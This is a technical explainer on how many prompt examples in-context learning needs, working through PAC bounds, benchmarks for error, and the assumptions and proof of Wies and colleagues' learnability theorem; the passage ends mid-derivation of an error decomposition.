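# How many examples in-context learning needs: PAC guarantees, transformers as learning algorithms, and lower bounds

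## What is counted when we ask how many examples in-context learning needs?

In-context learning is the ability of a pretrained model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Large language models acquire the ability during pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a very short prompt:

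maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, but the two finished pairs are enough. Each finished pair is an in-context example, meaning one input with its label, and k is the number of examples, so here k = 2. The unfinished item, chien, is the query. The task is the rule linking inputs to labels (here, French word to English word), and it stays the same throughout one prompt.

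Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies it to any adaptation of a model to its context, and the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 included plain instructions as well as examples. Theorems about sample size require a countable unit, so they are restricted to labelled examples. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) formalizes this for classification by defining a task as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. The k examples and the query are independent draws from that distribution, and the model must output the query's label.

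### What attention computes

Most of the theory concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens and represents each token as a vector. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, but usually whole inputs and labels in the mathematical studies. Attention layers then combine the vectors using weighted averages. For the query's position, a layer uses trained weight matrices to score each token in the prompt, and the scores determine how much each token contributes to the output.

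Standard transformers convert scores to weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The weights are then positive and add up to one. Two examples with scores 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 2, both weights become 0.5, even though the first score hasn't changed. Softmax is awkward in proofs because each weight depends on every score.

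Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores. In the form that Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, analyse, the prediction for a query x is

(1/k) · Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ Γ φ(x)

where φ turns an input into a list of features and Γ is a matrix. Pretraining sets both φ and Γ, and they stay frozen afterwards. The output is a polynomial in the labels and features, so its average over random prompts is much easier to calculate.

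Suppose such a layer has φ(x) = x and Γ = 1, and the task is y = 3x. From the examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3), the layer computes an average yᵢxᵢ of 3, and for the query x = 2 it correctly outputs 6. From (2, 6) and (−2, −6), which follow the same rule, it computes an average of 12 and outputs 24 for the same query. Outputting 6 would require Γ = 1/4, but the prompt cannot change Γ. The layer can estimate the slope from the prompt, but pretraining fixes how it scales that estimate for the typical size of the inputs.

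In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) simplify further by using uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight. They justify this by arguing that the order of independent examples carries no information about the task.

### PAC learning, with one bound worked in full

The standard way to state how much data a learner needs is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) still starts from the same definition. A class H contains candidate rules, each of which labels every input 0 or 1, and one of them is the true rule. The learner receives m labelled examples, with inputs drawn independently from some distribution D, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from D.

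H is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given m(ε, δ) examples, outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm must do this for every true rule in H, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The number of examples needed, m(ε, δ), is called the sample complexity. More generally, a PAC guarantee bounds the error to within ε of some benchmark, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the definition above, the benchmark is zero error.

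Both tolerances are unavoidable. Kanade explains in *Computational Learning Theory* that two rules can differ on a single input so rare that a sample will almost never contain it, so the definition requires only approximate correctness. The sample can also be unrepresentative by chance, and δ allows for that possibility.

For a finite class H, the bound has a short proof. Suppose the learner is consistent, meaning that it always outputs a rule in H that agrees with all m examples.

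1. Call a rule bad if its error is at least ε. One random example agrees with a given bad rule with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. All m independent examples agree with it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any bad rule survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). (This step, adding up the probabilities of separate failures, is the union bound.)
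4. Requiring that quantity to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The usual illustration is a conjunction of Boolean variables, a rule such as "x₁ and x₈ and not x₃". With 20 variables, each can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, so |H| = 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion rules. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 21.97 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the bound is 24.97 / 0.1, or 250 examples. A learner can therefore pick an adequate rule out of billions after seeing a tiny fraction of the more than one million possible inputs.

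The parameters affect the number of examples to very different degrees. Halving ε doubles it to 500, while cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, adds only 46. The number grows with the logarithm of the class size, so for conjunctions it grows linearly with the number of variables. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* gives 312 examples for 10 variables and 2,290 for 100.

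All this assumes that some rule in H fits perfectly. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, says that in practice there is typically no such rule. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The UW-Madison slides give the bound as m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²), which comes to 1,249 examples for the 20-variable class. The guarantee is also weaker, since it says only that the chosen rule's true error exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.1.

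### Why a frozen model needs two budgets

A prompt of k labelled examples looks like a PAC training set, but we can't simply set m = k and reuse the PAC formula. Its proof depends on facts about the learner that nobody has established for a pretrained transformer.

In the PAC setting, a learning algorithm turns data into a hypothesis. A frozen model produces no new weights, but as Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformers as Algorithms*, once the k examples are fixed, the model's output is a function of the query, and that function can serve as the hypothesis. The learning algorithm is then the map from the examples to that function, and the transformer computes this map.

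But pretraining produced this algorithm, so no designer has checked that it is consistent, as a person who writes a conjunction learner can. A transformer can contradict the examples in its own prompt, and then the second step of the proof does not apply. We also cannot compute log |H|, because we have no list of the rules a language model might extract from a prompt to serve as the class H.

The quantifiers also differ. PAC learning requires success for every rule in H and every input distribution, whereas Garg and colleagues' definition requires low average error when the task and inputs are drawn at random from specified distributions. If the excess error over a benchmark is never negative, Markov's inequality turns a bound on its average into a PAC-style statement. For example, if the excess averages 0.005, at most 5% of prompts can have an excess above 0.1. In general, the average must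 be at most δ times the error one wants to guarantee, so for δ = 0.05 it must be at least 20 times smaller.

The largest difference is in which data are counted. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 variables for 500,000 steps, with 64 random prompts per step. That makes 32 million prompts, each with its own randomly drawn function. The frozen model then predicted a new linear function accurately from 40 examples. It needed both the 32 million prompts and the 40 examples. Pretraining produces the learning algorithm and happens only once, but applying the algorithm to each new task takes a new set of examples in the prompt.

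The pretraining budget has several parts of its own. The papers use conflicting letters, so here is one set:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | in-context examples in the prompt at test time |
| M | distinct tasks in pretraining |
| N | training sequences in pretraining |
| p | examples in each training sequence |
| J | types of task in the pretraining mixture |
| ε, δ | permitted error above the benchmark, and permitted probability of failure |

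M and N can differ. In the run just described both were 32 million, but Garg and colleagues also generated training prompts from a pool of 10,000 functions, which makes M = 10,000 however large N is. The values of p and k can also differ. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) pretrain on sequences of 50 examples and test on prompts of up to 100.

Pretraining data and prompt examples are not freely interchangeable. Under squared loss, Wakayama and Suzuki split a model's expected error into two terms. The first is the model's distance from the best possible in-context predictor, which more pretraining can shrink. The second is the uncertainty about the task that remains after k examples, which no amount of pretraining on the same distribution removes. The PAC definition in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) also has separate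 sample-size functions for pretraining and the prompt.

### Measured against what?

A guarantee that the error is within ε of a benchmark depends heavily on the benchmark, and papers on in-context learning use at least four.

Wies and colleagues compare the model's error with the Bayes error of the task, the lowest error that any predictor could achieve with full knowledge of the task's distribution. The Bayes error is above zero only because the labels are partly random. This standard is strict because the model has to learn from k examples what the ideal predictor already knows.

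Wakayama and Suzuki, and Joo and Klabjan, compare the model with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected error when tasks come from a known distribution, here the pretraining distribution. The predictor and the model are given the same k examples. Under squared loss, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the posterior mean, which is the average of all tasks' answers to the query, with each task weighted by its probability given the examples.

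Li and colleagues' benchmark is the best algorithm that the transformer can represent. A small excess over this benchmark means that pretraining has found nearly the best setting of the weights, but even the best setting may perform poorly.

The fourth benchmark, which Kim and colleagues use, is the minimax rate. A method's worst-case error is its error on the task in a class where it does worst, and the minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can shrink that error as k grows. For functions of d variables with smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives that behave well), Kim and colleagues give the rate as k^(−2α/(2α+d)). With α = 2 and d = 4 that is k^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

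These can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a task is a hidden number w, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each example has a label equal to w plus independent normal noise of variance 1, and the error is the expected squared distance between the prediction and w. A model that always outputs the average of its k labels has error 1/k, which is 0.25 at k = 4.

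| Benchmark | Benchmark's error at k = 4 | Excess of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the task (w itself) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bayes-optimal predictor (sum of labels divided by k + 1) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Best of two algorithms: average the labels, or copy the last one | 0.25 | 0 |
| Minimax over all real w | 0.25 | 0 |

The model is perfect by the last two standards, but all of its error counts against it by the first. The choice of standard can also change which predictor ranks higher. The Bayes-optimal predictor pulls its guesses towards zero, which lowers its error on average across tasks, but for a task with w = 3 its error at k = 4 is 0.52, about twice that of the plain average. A model that copied the Bayes-optimal predictor exactly would therefore do poorly by a worst-case standard.

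The choice of ε has a similar effect. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, least squares, the optimal method there, reaches zero error at k = 20. The transformer's error at that point is 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. If the target is an error of 0.02, 20 examples are enough for both methods. If the target is 0.001, 20 are still enough for least squares, but the transformer needs more, and its error is 0.0006 at k = 40. Joo and Klabjan measure this difference with the performance ratio, which is the smallest k at which the model meets a given error target divided by the smallest k at which the best method meets it.

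### Finding the task and learning its details

When pretraining covers a mixture of J task types, the model uses the examples in a prompt for both task identification and within-task learning. Task identification means working out which known task or type of task the prompt comes from. Within-task learning means estimating the details once the type is known. In the French prompt, a model that already has both vocabularies only has to identify the task. In the 20-variable regression, it has to estimate 20 new coefficients. Garg and colleagues set up their experiment partly because it was unclear to what extent large language models learn new tasks from a prompt rather than look up tasks from their training data.

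The speed of identification depends on how different the candidate tasks look, and the usual measure of that is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · ln(P(z)/Q(z)),

with the sum running over the possible examples z. It is the average evidence, in units called nats, that one example from P gives for P over Q. Suppose that under task P a label is 1 with probability 0.9, and under task Q with probability 0.5. A label of 1 multiplies the odds for P by 1.8, and a label of 0 multiplies them by 0.2. The average logarithm, when P is true, is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so starting from even odds it takes about 13 examples for the expected evidence to get there. With Q as the true task the figure is 0.51 nats per example, because the measure is not symmetric.

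### Sufficient numbers and necessary numbers

An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of examples proved sufficient. A lower bound is a number proved necessary, meaning that with fewer examples every possible learner fails on at least one task in the class. The 250 examples for conjunctions are an upper bound, so the derivation does not show that 249 examples, or even 50, would be too few.

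A number of examples that is proved sufficient can be far larger than the number needed. Kanade analyses one conjunction learner in two ways. The learner starts with every variable and its negation in its rule, then deletes any term that a positive example contradicts. The first analysis bounds the chance that each harmful term survives, and requires (2n/ε) · ln(2n/δ) examples for n variables, which is 2,674 for n = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Because the learner is consistent, the second analysis can apply the finite-class bound, which requires only 250. The algorithm, task and tolerances are the same in both, so the roughly tenfold reduction comes from the better proof.

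The bound of 250 is also loose. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of billions of rules as if no two ever failed together, although many of the rules are nearly identical. The calculation also treats every bad rule as if its error were only just ε, which is the hardest case to detect. According to the UW-Madison slides, sample complexity bounds are generally not tight. Proved lower bounds for conjunctions are far below 250.

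The necessary and sufficient numbers of examples sometimes match. In the hidden-number task, no method can guarantee an error of 0.25 for every w with fewer than four examples, and the plain average guarantees it with four. The two numbers are seldom that close in results for transformers. A proof that a model attains the minimax rate usually leaves constant factors unspecified, and these can matter more than the rate. If the lower bound on the error is 1/√k and the upper bound is 100/√k, the rates are the same, but the sufficient number of examples for any given error target is 10,000 times the necessary number.

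## What does the first PAC guarantee for in-context learning prove?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) models pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between unobserved states and emitting a token from each. Each document begins with a random draw of a task (a "concept" in the paper), which fixes the probabilities of moving between states. A biography task, for example, makes it likely that a nationality follows a name and an occupation follows the nationality.

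A model trained on such documents predicts better if it can infer which task produced the text so far, and it can use the same inference to answer a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the biography task explains the text better than the other tasks do, so "Marie Curie was" is likely to be followed by a nationality.

The difficulty is that a prompt is not a typical pretraining document. Biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is improbable even under the true task, and may count as evidence against it. Xie and colleagues prove that the true task wins if each example carries enough evidence to outweigh its join:

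Σⱼ KLⱼ(true task ‖ other task) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the KL divergence over the tokens of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the example's unnatural start and from the delimiter (the newline or similar token that separates examples). If the inequality holds for every other task, the model's most probable label converges to the best possible one as k goes to infinity.

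The theorem gives no error bound for any finite k, and it assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. It is also restricted to hidden Markov models. Two years later, Wies, Levine and Shashua removed all three limitations, but they needed other strong assumptions.

### The definition

Wies and colleagues define learnability for two classes at once. H is a class of possible pretraining distributions, and H̃ is a class of tasks. The tasks in H̃ are in-context learnable after pretraining on a distribution D from H if there are a pretraining algorithm and two functions, m_H(ε, δ) and m_H̃(ε, δ), with the following property. For every ε, every δ and every task in H̃, if

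N > m_H(ε, δ) and k > m_H̃(ε, δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the N pretraining sequences and the k examples,

(error of the frozen model) − (Bayes error of the task) ≤ ε.

The error is the probability that the model's top-ranked label for a new query is wrong. Pretraining does not depend on which task will come up, so one frozen model has to work for every task in H̃.

The definition also has an efficiency requirement, which changed between versions. The preprint by Wies and colleagues calls H̃ efficiently learnable if both functions are polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. The published version is far stricter, requiring them to be polynomial in ln(1/ε), ln(1/δ) and ln|H̃|. The number of examples in the prompt can meet this requirement, but the number of pretraining sequences might not, because the theorem's assumption about pretraining only guarantees that it is polynomial in 1/ε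 and 1/δ. For pretraining, the main theorem's conclusion that the tasks are "efficiently" learnable therefore follows only under the preprint's definition.

### What the theorem assumes

A task τ in this setting is a whole distribution over text, P_τ, and covers the inputs as well as the labels. An example consists of L tokens drawn from P_τ. The first L − 1 are the input and the last one is the label. Pretraining text comes from a mixture that picks task τ with prior probability π(τ) and then draws text from P_τ. With ↵ for the delimiter, the assumptions are:

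1. Pretraining is learnable. Given enough sequences, the model's probability for every next token, after every possible prefix, is within Δ_pre of the true one: |f(token | prefix) − P_D(token | prefix)| < Δ_pre.
2. Text after a delimiter is almost independent of the text before it. For some constant c₁ between 0 and 1, every task τ and all strings s₁ and s₂, c₁ ≤ P_τ(s₂) / P_τ(s₂ | s₁↵) ≤ 1/c₁.
3. No token is ever close to impossible: P_τ(token | s) > c₂ > 0 for every token, string s and task τ.
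4. No task is too rare: π(τ) ≥ c₃ > 0.
5. Labels are clear-cut. For every input, the most probable label beats every other label by a margin of at least 4(1 − c₁²).
6. Tasks look different. For the true task τ* and any other task τ, one example carries KL(P_τ*‖P_τ) > 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) nats of evidence.

The assumption about pretraining is strong because it covers every prefix, however rare. Ordinary pretraining minimizes average loss over typical text. If all few-shot prompts together made up a billionth of that text, a model could get every one of them wrong and its average error would hardly change. By requiring accuracy on every prefix, Wies and colleagues assume that what the model learned from ordinary text carries over to prompts.

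In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a transformer had a slightly better validation loss than an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, but was less accurate at in-context learning. They trained small models on 1,000 synthetic documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from a mixture of five tasks. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and the LSTM reached 1.35. On prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, the transformer was right 85% of the time and the LSTM 96%. A perfect predictor would have scored 100%, because the correct label was defined as the most probable token.

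The floor on task priors also limits the number of tasks to 1/c₃, or 1,000 if c₃ = 0.001, because probabilities add up to one. The theorem doesn't cover Garg and colleagues' regression experiments, because they draw linear functions from a continuous distribution, which gives each function probability zero.

### The proof

Take the true task τ* and one wrong task τ, and compare how probable each makes the prompt. If the examples were independent, the logarithm of the ratio would be a sum with one term per example. Near-independence across the delimiter means that this is almost right, and the floor on token probabilities limits how much the delimiter tokens can distort it. The appendix combines these corrections into

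ln [P_τ(prompt) / P_τ*(prompt)] ≤ Σᵢ ln [P_τ(exampleᵢ) / P_τ*(exampleᵢ)] + 4k ln(1/(c₁c₂)).

Each term of the sum averages −KL, by the definition of the KL divergence. A particular prompt may be unlucky, so Wies and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its mean. Here each term lies between −L ln(1/c₂) and L ln(1/c₂). Once k exceeds 16L² ln(1/δ) ln²(1/c₂) / KL², the sum is below −k·KL/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. Half the expected evidence is then certain to be there, and

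P_τ(prompt) / P_τ*(prompt) < exp(−(k/2) · (KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)))).

The central result is that if KL exceeds 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), the wrong task's likelihood relative to the true one shrinks exponentially in k. The 8 is twice the 4 in the previous inequality because the proof discounts half of the evidence to allow for chance.

A model that has learned the mixture perfectly averages over tasks, with weights proportional to each task's prior times its likelihood. The prior can favour a wrong task by a factor of at most 1/c₃. The query can also mislead, because it might be a very unusual input for the true task, with probability as low as c₂^L. Near-independence adds a factor of 1/c₁². The proof therefore requires every wrong task's likelihood ratio to fall below

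r = Δ · c₁² · c₂^L · c₃ / 5,

where Δ is the margin between the best label and its rival. That is a tiny number, but the ratio shrinks exponentially, so k grows only with ln(1/r). The true task then dominates the average, and the margin in the mixture's prediction is still above Δ/2 − (1 − c₁²).

The last step deals with imperfect pretraining. If the query's margin Δ is at least 8Δ_pre, the label assumption ensures that 1 − c₁² is at most Δ/4, so the remaining margin is above Δ/4, which is at least 2Δ_pre. The model's probability for each label is off by less than Δ_pre, so the two errors cannot reverse the ranking, and the model picks the same label as the ideal predictor. If the margin is below 8Δ_pre, the model may pick the wrong label, but this adds less than 8Δ_pre to the error because the two labels are almost equally likely. Setting Δ_pre = ε/8 completes the proof. For ε = 0.1, the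 model has to be within 0.0125 of the true probability after every prefix.

Put together, the number of examples that suffices is the larger of

16L² ln(1/δ) ln²(1/c₂) / KL² and 2 ln(1/r) / (KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))).

As written, the bound rules out one wrong task with probability 1 − δ, but the posterior argument requires ruling out all wrong tasks simultaneously. A union bound fixes this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln((J − 1)/δ), where J is the number of tasks. The increase is modest because J is at most 1/c₃.

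### Do the assumptions hold for plausible numbers?

For independence across the delimiter, c₁ must be at least 0.866. A margin is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so 4(1 − c₁²) ≤ 1.

| c₁ | Most that earlier text may raise the probability of later text | Label margin required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 15% | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.08 |

At c₁ = 0.87, the theorem covers only tasks whose labels are nearly certain. An appendix to the published version shows that any margin above 1 − c₁² (0.24 at c₁ = 0.87) is enough if pretraining is more accurate, but the theorem itself keeps the stricter condition.

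The condition applies to every pair of strings, and natural text breaks it easily, although Wies and colleagues argue that consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent once the task is known. If a surname occurs in one paragraph in 10,000, but in one in five of the paragraphs that follow a mention of it, then some strings become at least 2,000 times more probable after that mention, and c₁ is at most 0.0005. Treating each subject as a separate task would make the name less surprising, but there would be far more tasks, each with a smaller prior, and many would be hard to tell apart.

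The token floor causes more trouble. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ cannot exceed 1/50,000, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Then ln(1/c₂) is 10.8, and with c₁ = 0.87 the condition on KL becomes

KL > 8 × (10.82 + 0.14) = 87.7 nats per example.

One example with that much evidence typically multiplies the odds for the true task by about 10³⁸. The coin-like tasks of the previous section provide 0.37 nats per example, so they would need about 240 examples to provide as much evidence. The lemma therefore guarantees identification only when a single typical example is nearly enough to identify the task.

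87.7 nats is the most favourable case. If c₂ were 1/50,000, all tokens would be equally likely under every task, so no two tasks could differ. If c₂ is one in a billion, which is still generous for the least suitable word in a sentence, the condition rises to 167 nats.

Long examples can meet the 87.7-nat requirement. At 100 tokens per example, it amounts to less than one nat per token, and text in two different languages may well differ by that much. But each token contributes less than ln(1/c₂) nats, so an example needs at least nine tokens whatever the vocabulary, and "maison → house" is too short.

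### The missing factor of 8

In both the preprint and the published version, the main theorem states the condition as KL > ln(1/(c₁c₂)), without the factor of 8. With c₁ = 0.87 and the same vocabulary, the threshold is then 11.0 nats instead of 87.7. But the proof relies on the lemma, which includes the factor of 8 in both versions, so the proof as written supports only the stronger condition.

The weaker condition is still nearly right, at least when the prompt's labels are correct. Joining the examples can multiply the wrong task's likelihood by 1/c₁ per example and the true task's by c₁. The delimiter can multiply the true task's likelihood by a further c₂ if that task makes a newline very unlikely at that point, but it cannot raise the wrong task's likelihood. Together, these effects can reduce the true task's log-likelihood advantage by 2 ln(1/c₁) + ln(1/c₂) per example, or 11.1 nats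 in the same numerical example. Any KL above that is enough if k is large enough. The appendix arrives at a larger number because it applies the delimiter factor to both tasks, allows for false labels, rounds up and then doubles the result.

Even 11.1 nats is a lot of evidence to require from one typical example, equivalent to odds of about 66,000 to 1. Nearly all of it is needed to offset the possibility that the delimiter strongly favours a wrong task. If a newline is about equally likely after an example under every task, as Xie and colleagues assume, this requirement mostly disappears.

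### How many examples does the bound ask for?

Suppose a mixture has 1,000 equally likely tasks, and each example has L = 100 tokens and KL = 150 nats. With c₁ = 0.95, c₂ = 10⁻⁶, a margin of Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, all the conditions hold. The KL is above 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), which is about 111 nats, and the margin is above the required 0.39.

The first expression in the bound, which guards against an unlucky prompt, comes to 4,067 examples, and the second, which drives the likelihood ratio below r, comes to 72. The union bound over the 999 wrong tasks raises the first to about 13,400 examples. That would make the prompt 1.3 million tokens long, even though an exact Bayesian calculation would usually identify the right task after one or two examples.

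Most of this excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each term. With the token floor, each term can range from −1,382 to +1,382 nats per example. A wrong task could gain 1,382 nats from a single example, and the inequality allows for this even if such examples almost never occur.

Whatever the tasks, KL is always below L ln(1/c₂), so the first part of the bound is always above 16 ln(1/δ), or 48 examples for δ = 0.05. The theorem therefore never covers a prompt with five or ten examples at 95% confidence. With so few examples, behaviour can depend on details that the guarantee leaves out, such as their order. Xie and colleagues tested a four-layer transformer on all 24 orders of sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set.

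The bound has the right form of dependence on its parameters. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of 1/δ and of 1/c₃, so rare tasks and high confidence require few additional examples. The allowed error ε often has no effect on the number of examples, though a smaller ε requires more pretraining. With c₁ = 0.95, every query has a margin of at least 0.39, so for any ε below 0.39 the last step of the proof puts every query in the large-margin group. The model then matches the ideal predictor on all of them, and its excess error is zero.

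### Why false labels do no harm

Wies and colleagues' lemma still holds when the labels in the prompt are replaced with random ones. Changing one token changes an example's probability under any task by a factor of at most 1/c₂, so a random label reduces the evidence for the true task over a wrong one by at most 2 ln(1/c₂) nats per example. The condition with the 8 already allows for this loss, so the inputs alone provide enough evidence to identify the task.

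Suppose the mixture contains sentiment labelling of film reviews and topic labelling of news articles. Scrambling the labels in a prompt of film reviews leaves the reviews themselves recognisable, so the posterior still concentrates on the sentiment task. The model then labels the query using the rule it learned in pretraining. Wies and colleagues conclude that in this setting in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than ...", and cite experiments in which random labels barely reduced accuracy.

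This robustness is a drawback when a user deliberately reverses the labels and wants the model to do the same, because the theorem guarantees that a long enough prompt will produce the unreversed answer. Adding a reversed-sentiment task to the mixture wouldn't help, because the two tasks would have the same inputs, so only the label could distinguish them. The label is a single token and supplies less than ln(1/c₂) nats of evidence, which is below the required separation with or without the factor of 8.

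The theorem thus excludes any mixture in which two tasks share their inputs and differ only in their labels. Examples are translating single French words into English and into German, if each translation is one token, and labelling the same articles by sentiment and by topic. According to a footnote in the published version, labels should matter when they are the main difference between tasks. That is plausible, but the theorem gives no guarantee for such tasks because they fail the separation condition.

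### Tasks outside the mixture

A task that never occurs in pretraining has a prior of zero, so Bayes' rule also gives it a posterior of zero, however well it fits the prompt. The posterior instead concentrates on whichever pretraining task fits best. For example, pretraining might mix two tasks, one where the label is 1 with probability 0.9 and one where the probability is 0.5, while the prompt comes from a new task where it is 0.3. The 0.5 task is closer to the new one in KL divergence, at 0.08 nats per example against 1.03, so the posterior concentrates on it. After a thousand examples, the ideal predictor for this mixture still puts the probability at 0.5, although counting the labels would give an estimate close to 0.3.

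Xie and colleagues saw something similar in their synthetic data. When they drew prompts from five random tasks absent from pretraining, a four-layer transformer failed to learn them in context. Wies and colleagues list learning new tasks as an open question, and note that large language models can apparently learn some of them.

One way around the limit is to build new tasks from familiar parts. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks made of s steps in sequence, with D possible operations at each step. There are D^s such tasks, but about D ln(100Ds) randomly chosen training tasks are enough for some learner to handle them all. With ten operations and five steps, that is 86 training tasks for a class of 100,000. The theorem shows that such a learner exists, but not that a transformer trained in the usual way becomes one.

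Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) also rely on composition in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. They accept that a model cannot select a task with zero prior probability, and bound the error when the model instead carries out a given plan made of known subtasks. Errors accumulate along the plan, so one badly learned subtask can spoil the result. They leave open how the model would find the plan.

### Results under weaker assumptions

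For tasks inside the mixture, Tong and colleagues show that the error falls exponentially in k for any KL above zero and any prior above zero, down to a floor set by the model's imperfect pretraining. Their examples are exactly independent given the task, and prompts of this form already occur in pretraining, so the examples don't have to outweigh misleading evidence from unnatural joins. The result holds "for all sufficiently large" k, and they don't calculate how large that is.

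*Blink of an eye* (2025) also assumes exact independence, but measures separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Once there are enough examples for the distance between the true task and the rest to reach at least 1 − ε², the prediction error is at most ε times a factor that depends on the tasks' prior weights. The number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the full context.

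Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, go further in other respects. Their theorem has no token floor and no separation condition, it allows the examples to depend on one another, and it covers continuous families of tasks such as linear regression. It bounds the average divergence, per example, between the true task and a task drawn from the posterior. One version of the bound (for their parameter ρ = 1/2) is

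3 ln(1/π(τ*)) / k, plus a term of order (ln k)/k,

where π(τ*) is now the prior density at the true task. Going from a density of 0.1 to 0.001 triples the first term, so a task that is a hundred times rarer needs three times as many examples to bring that term down to the same level. The decline is much slower than exponential because a continuous family contains tasks arbitrarily close to the true one, and no finite prompt can exclude them all. This does less damage than it might seem, since tasks that close make almost the same predictions.

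Azizian and Hasan tested the role of the prior by training transformers on linear regression with an unlimited supply of pretraining tasks. Models pretrained on distributions with heavier tails, which give more weight to unusual tasks, did better on test tasks far from the centre and worse on those near it.

Their theorem assumes a Bayes-optimal model and prompts drawn from the true task's own distribution, so it covers neither imperfect pretraining nor the unnatural joins between examples. Tong and colleagues account for imperfect pretraining but don't give a number of examples, and *Blink of an eye* accounts for neither problem. Wies and colleagues' theorem covers both and gives an explicit number, which is partly why its constants are large. Later work on identification rates has focused on how much more context is needed when there are many candidate tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki find that,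 for equally well separated task types, the context needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of types.

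## How fast does a prompt reveal which task it comes from?

Identifying the type of task often takes far fewer examples than learning the specific task. If pretraining mixes straight lines with sine waves, a few points may be enough to show that a task is a line, but estimating its slope can take many more if the labels are noisy. Evidence against a clearly different task type compounds with each example, while the slope estimate improves only gradually.

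### Adding up the evidence

For two candidate tasks A and B, Bayes' rule gives

ln [P(A | examples) / P(B | examples)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ ln [P_A(exampleᵢ) / P_B(exampleᵢ)].

The left side is the log-odds for A. It starts at the prior log-odds, and each independent example adds a term. If A is the true task, each example raises the log-odds by KL(A‖B) on average. When both tasks have the same input distribution, the input probabilities cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the labels given the inputs.

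Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.01 and each example gives an average of 1 nat of evidence for A. The log-odds of A start at ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6 and average k − 4.6 after k examples. This average passes +4.6, which is odds of 100 to 1 for A, at the tenth example.

Individual prompts vary widely around that average. If the labels are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 under A and √2 under B, the divergence is exactly 1 nat. After ten examples, the log-odds of A over B have a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so B is still more probable than A in about 11% of prompts. The average posterior probability of B doesn't fall below 0.01 until k = 20.

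### Dividing the error in two

Wakayama and Suzuki split the expected error into a part that pretraining can shrink and a part that it cannot, and the proof is short. They measure error as the squared difference between the prediction and f(x), the true function's value at the query, so the error excludes label noise.

Fix one prompt. Let a be the model's prediction and b the posterior mean of f(x), which is the Bayes-optimal prediction. Then

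(f(x) − a)² = (f(x) − b)² + 2(f(x) − b)(b − a) + (b − a)².

Now average over the tasks that could have produced the prompt, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The middle term vanishes, because b − a is fixed and f(x) − b averages zero. The first term becomes the posterior variance of f(x). Averaging over prompts as well gives

expected error = average of (model − Bayes-optimal prediction)² + average posterior variance.

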